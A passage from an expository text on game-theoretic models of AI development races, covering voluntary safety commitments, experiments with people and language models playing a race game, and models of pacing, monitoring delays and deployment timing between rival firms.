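1 − 1/(sNH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N,

while the lower one stays at 1 − 1/s. At s = 1.5, five teams become safe of their own accord only if the setback risk exceeds about 0.94. Han and colleagues find that the dilemma zone grows in long races as well.

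Han and colleagues (2021) point out that punishing all unsafe work would, in the low-risk zone, suppress haste that benefits the companies, and that regulators rarely know early on which zone a technology is in. They propose voluntary commitments instead. Before a short race begins, companies can offer to bind themselves to safety. If both accept, the other company or an outside institution sanctions anyone who breaks the promise. Companies that refuse to commit may do as they like, and a company willing to commit plays unsafe against them.

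Commitment works better than retaliation because a company responds to its rival's refusal to commit before the first move. The company that refuses gains no head start, since its rival is also unsafe from the beginning. It chooses between a safe race, worth about 51 per round, and an unsafe one, worth about 77(1 − p_r). If committing reduces payoffs only slightly, companies that commit do better at risks above 0.34, which is exactly when safety is better for both. At lower risks, companies decline to commit and accept the danger of an unsafe race.

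The sanction targets companies that promise safety and then cheat. Unlike ordinary retaliation, it slows the offender down. In one setting it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and also slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat loses the race and the prize. The scheme therefore needs someone who can both detect a broken promise and slow the company that broke it. A laboratory could hardly do that to a rival by itself, but a government that controls computing power or market access perhaps could.

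### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this race on people recruited online, 338 of whom are in the main analysis. Each participant played a company against one opponent. A safe move advanced the company one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Income per round was the same as in the table near the start of this section. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

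Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of their moves that had been unsafe. Participants could see their opponent's moves, progress and accumulated risk throughout.

Before collecting data, the two researchers predicted that people would play more safely under a maximum risk of 90% than under 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. Participants chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers added the 10% group afterwards, and its participants chose the unsafe move somewhat more often, 64% of the time.

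Theory had suggested far more extreme behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the game with the three familiar strategies and a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. When players strongly imitate success, the predicted share of unsafe moves is 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. The sharp drop at 90% risk comes partly from the rule that losers face no setback. A conditional player who falls half a step behind an unsafe opponent therefore keeps its income, while the winner bears the risk. The model came close to the real figures only when they made imitation weak and random experimentation frequent. With that much noise, the fit is poor evidence that people followed these strategies.

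The same analysis shows that unconditional safety is fragile when a tiny lead wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe opponent accepts a 10% chance of a setback to win the whole prize instead of half.

After the planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents. In a regression on the previous round's events, the odds of an unsafe move were more than twice as high after the opponent had made one. Part of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than copying. The estimated effect was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe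 moves later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the leader was less likely to switch to unsafe play (p = 0.048), but this result is not significant when the regression omits the participant's first move (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimate reverses, and leaders are slightly more likely to play unsafe again. A rival's unsafe move is therefore the better-supported trigger, and both findings need a new experiment designed to test them.

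### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe move when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is much closer to the theoretical prediction than people's play was.

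GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human rate. But in a statistical model built to predict each player's next move, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe only 22% of the time, but the opponent's last move carried 51% of the weight, close to the human figure. Individual people also varied far more than repeated runs of any one model. Anyone using language models to forecast a race could therefore predict rivals' average behaviour correctly but still misjudge how they would react to each other.

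It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but it worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Instructions also affected how the models played. Telling a model to act as a bold rather than a cautious executive raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference.

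The researchers found no consistent effect of the number of players in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results neither confirm nor refute the prediction that races with more players are more dangerous, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

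Both studies used the same stopping rule for all participants and did not vary the length of the race, so the evolutionary models' central claim, that safety spreads when the finish is far away, has not yet been tested directly. With nine expected rounds, the prize of 100 points was worth about 11 points per round, compared with 4 from the market, which puts both experiments in the short-timeline range. Researchers could test a long timeline without running longer sessions by cutting the prize to 5 points. The prize would then be worth about half a point per round, and the income that players could lose to retaliation would be a significant part of what was at stake.

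## Racing or slowing down when rivals can respond and disaster is shared

For retaliation to deter a defector, it has to come soon enough as well as hurt enough. In the simple repeated game, let a, c and d again be a company's incomes per round from mutual cooperation, defecting alone and mutual defection, and w the weight of the next round. If a rival playing grim trigger takes k rounds to notice a defection, the defector earns c in all k of them, and the condition for cooperation becomes

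wᵏ ≥ (c − a)/(c − d).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2. At w = 0.9, cooperation survives a delay of six rounds (wᵏ = 0.53) but not seven (wᵏ = 0.48). At w = 0.99, it survives a delay of up to 68 rounds.

The simple game probably makes slow detection look less harmful than it is. In the game, a defector loses its whole advantage once the rival retaliates, but a developer that secretly sped up would still be ahead after its rival found out.

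### The 2026 calls for pacing

In 2026, many people at the leading AI companies said they would like to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum that January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according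 to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is wrong about the game if Hassabis meant what he said, because a player who would pause if everyone else did is in a stag hunt. But a firm that intended to keep racing could easily say the same thing. The models help show when a firm would have a reason to follow through.

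### Two firms and a moving safety level

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which covers technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

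A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. So α measures what the firm gains from its own progress, and β measures what it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance. The firms discount future profits at rate r. The actual risk of disaster may rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety. The effective hazard, h, is the constant risk per unit of time that would make racing from the safety level exactly as valuable as it is under the actual risk.

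| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

A racing firm moves faster than a pacing one by 1 − g. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and below the first cutoff this extra growth is worth more to them than the risk. They would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement, so the conflict there is between the firms and everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about society's losses.

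The second cutoff comes from considering a leader whose rival will never slow down. By pacing for a while, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α, since the rival's progress hurts it equally either way. Above the cutoff, escaping the risk is worth more than that growth, so racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. This argument applies only to a firm with a lead. If the firms are level, neither can reduce the risk by slowing down alone, because the other will carry on past the safety level.

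This example assumes α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and a hazard that is a constant 0.9 above the safety level. The values below are for two firms that start level with each other and with safety, and are expressed as multiples of current profit per unit of time.

- Pacing for ever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] = 1/2.5 = 0.400.
- Racing for ever is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + h] = 1/2.9 = 0.345.

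Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. Racing straight away gives the leader a payoff of 0.345. Pacing until the rival catches up gives it about 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but only 0.340 if the rival races regardless. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

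The size of the lead also matters. With these numbers, a leader will let a cooperative rival catch up only if its lead is below about 0.29, where its profits are about 2.4 times the rival's. A firm with a larger lead would keep racing even if it were certain the rival would cooperate, which suggests that a pacing agreement is easier to reach while the leading firms are close.

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because a firm that stays level with safety gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.45, which previously allowed only racing as an equilibrium, now allows only pacing. The effect is weaker if the risk starts at zero and builds gradually above the safety level. In that case, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

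### Why immediate punishment is enough

The three zones assume that firms react only to current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider grim trigger, with permanent racing as the punishment. They prove that this can sustain pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing, provided that the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff. (Above it, the threat to race for ever would not be credible.)

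Because rivals respond quickly, this condition is much easier to meet than the one in the simple repeated game, where cooperation can fail even though both players prefer it. If k is 0, then wᵏ is 1, and a defector never gets a round in which it alone defects, so it can only swap joint pacing for joint racing.

However, cooperation between the firms does not always make the public safe. When the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, and r + h is less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety level than by pacing. The model also has no prize for finishing first, and neither firm can win outright, so a defector always has a rival left to punish it.

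### Progress that a rival cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between internal and released models as a lag, L, before new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. Both firms then race at full speed, so the first firm keeps that lead until a disaster occurs.

The table uses the same α, β, r and g as before, with a constant hazard. Pacing is worth 0.400 in every row.

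| Hazard | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit |

The time units are arbitrary, but the discount rate makes them somewhat easier to interpret. At r = 3, a profit 0.61 units away is worth about a sixth of the same profit today, so at a hazard of 0.9 firms can sustain pacing through a long period of secrecy. At a hazard of 0.6, they can sustain it only if the period of secrecy is short enough that profits lose no more than about a quarter of their value. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is moderate and the firms only weakly prefer pacing.

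To shorten the lag, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders who track a company's internal research, and name the evaluation organisation METR as an example. The idea has some support in the industry. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles for legislation that Amodei (2026) proposed in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* include evaluators with "employee-like access". In the model, though, evaluators can make pacing possible but cannot guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Below the first cutoff, no amount of openness leads to pacing.

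### Stopping for good, and whom to trust

*Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models two firms that cannot resume development once they stop. Both advance at full speed until then. Only development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they keep their profits without further risk. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops and knows the other is rational, neither continues beyond the point where the hazard reaches α. When one firm stops there, any further risk depends on the rival alone, and the rival stops too because it has more to lose than to gain by continuing.

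If stopping is permanent and monitoring is perfect, racing for ever is not an equilibrium, though it can be when firms are free to restart. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their argument depends on this permanence. If firms could resume, the threat of doing so might prolong the race, or it might help them stop earlier.

Now suppose that news of a stop takes a random time to reach the rival, averaging 1/ω. In the main example, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and the hazard is a constant 1. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, racing for ever is worth 1.18, and stopping beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. A firm gains by stopping first, against a rival that will race until it hears the news, if

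ω > rα/(h − α + β) = 1/15,

which means an average delay of less than 15 time units. With slower news, racing for ever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. With faster news, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they may hold out for a while.

The limit of 15 units is generous because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance that the rival will hear in time justifies the risk. The limit also depends on the rival responding sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops. Two rational firms can then end the race either by both stopping on an agreed date without waiting for proof, or by one stopping first and the other following when it hears.

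Suppose each firm thinks its rival has about an 8% chance of being rational. In the other 92% of cases, stopping achieves nothing and the firm loses 0.44, so the expected loss is 0.40. For stopping to be worthwhile, each benefit in the table, which already accounts for the 8% chance, must exceed that loss.

| Average delay | Benefit of stopping at the agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Benefit of stopping first instead of racing on | Result |
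|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.08 | Rational firms may stop together or race for ever |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | Both always race for ever |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | One can stop first and the other follow |

Better monitoring hurts at first because it makes waiting less risky. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof may race on long after its rival has stopped, risking disaster for little gain, so it prefers to stop on the agreed date. When news is faster, it would rather keep racing until it sees that the rival has stopped. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first only when news is faster still. In the example, stopping together fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile below about 0.56.

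With these numbers, the harm occurs only in a narrow range of distrust, in which each firm gives its rival between about a 7% and a 12% chance of being rational. At higher levels of trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails. Below about 5%, even instant monitoring cannot end the race. This is a reason to avoid limited monitoring between rivals that deeply distrust each other, but a weak argument against monitoring in general.

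### Why openness helps here and hurts in the one-shot race

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's one-shot race, public knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, because teams can use it to decide how much to cut safety but not to respond to a rival's cuts. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms get information while they can still act on it. A firm that speeds up loses its head start sooner, and a firm that stops can show its rival that it has stopped.

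A real monitoring scheme would provide both kinds of information, because an evaluator's report that a rival has sped up also shows how close the rival is. Such reports should do more good early in a race, when there is plenty of time to respond, than near a finish that ends the game. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) similarly argues that verification calms the race while a rival is far from being able to deploy AGI, but that a player who sees the rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system first.

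### When a worse disaster does not slow the race

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a higher hazard makes firms more willing to slow down. Tan's paper, revised in May 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. It is worth V to the first to deploy if it works safely, which has probability q. Deployment costs I, and a failure costs both players D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

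- qV − (1 − q)D − I for deploying first, and
- −(1 − q)D for letting the rival deploy first.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player or its rival deploys first, so a player prefers to go first whenever V > I/q, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − q)D]/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players deploy there even though they expect to lose.

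Suppose, for illustration, that q = 0.8 and I = 10. Players deploy once V passes 12.5, but they expect a loss until V reaches 37.5 if D is 100, or 262.5 if D is 1,000. The gap between these thresholds widens as D grows, although Tan's proof reverses its sign. A worse disaster therefore does not make players deploy earlier, but more of the deployments they would have made anyway carry an expected loss.

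The result depends on what happens when a player waits. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the rival deploys at the same level of risk, so waiting never makes anyone safer. The rival's acceleration is, in Tan's words, "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If the rival would instead wait too, and both would then get 0, each player does better to wait as long as the other does, because deploying alone in the suicide region has a negative expected value. The region then becomes a stag hunt, and a larger D widens the range in which mutual restraint can hold.

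Tan's pessimism is still justified if both players are sure that somebody will deploy before long. Each then wants to deploy just before the other, which pushes deployment earlier and earlier from the expected date, much as cooperation breaks down from the last round backwards in a repeated game whose end is known. The two models differ mainly in whether a player that holds back can expect its rival to do the same.

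This disagreement leads to different predictions about how developers would react to a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe. Tan expects such an accident to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident could move firms from the zone where only racing is possible into one where pacing is possible, if it convinced them that the hazard was higher.

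Fear of disaster can even speed up Tan's race if each player believes it is more careful than its rival. Deploying first then adds D times the difference between the chance of success a player gives itself and the chance it gives its rival. In the example with D = 100, a player that puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70% gains 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

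Tan proposes two remedies. One is a penalty that only the deploying player pays, which does not cancel out. The penalty would have to be 2D to match what is best for both players together, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against a global catastrophe. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, giving the loser 40% of the prize would raise the value at which players deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits both players jointly.

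Fudenberg and Koh also describe a case in which greater danger prolongs a race, but for a different reason. In this case, existing systems stay dangerous forever, so stopping does not remove the risk. A firm should then stop only when α, its gain from further progress, is at most h′/(r + h), where h is the existing hazard and h′ is the rate at which further progress raises the permanent hazard. With r = 0.1 and h′ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.25 when h is 0.1 but only 0.05 when h is 0.9. A firm with α = 0.1 would therefore stop at the lower hazard but continue at the higher one, because it would have so little future left to protect.
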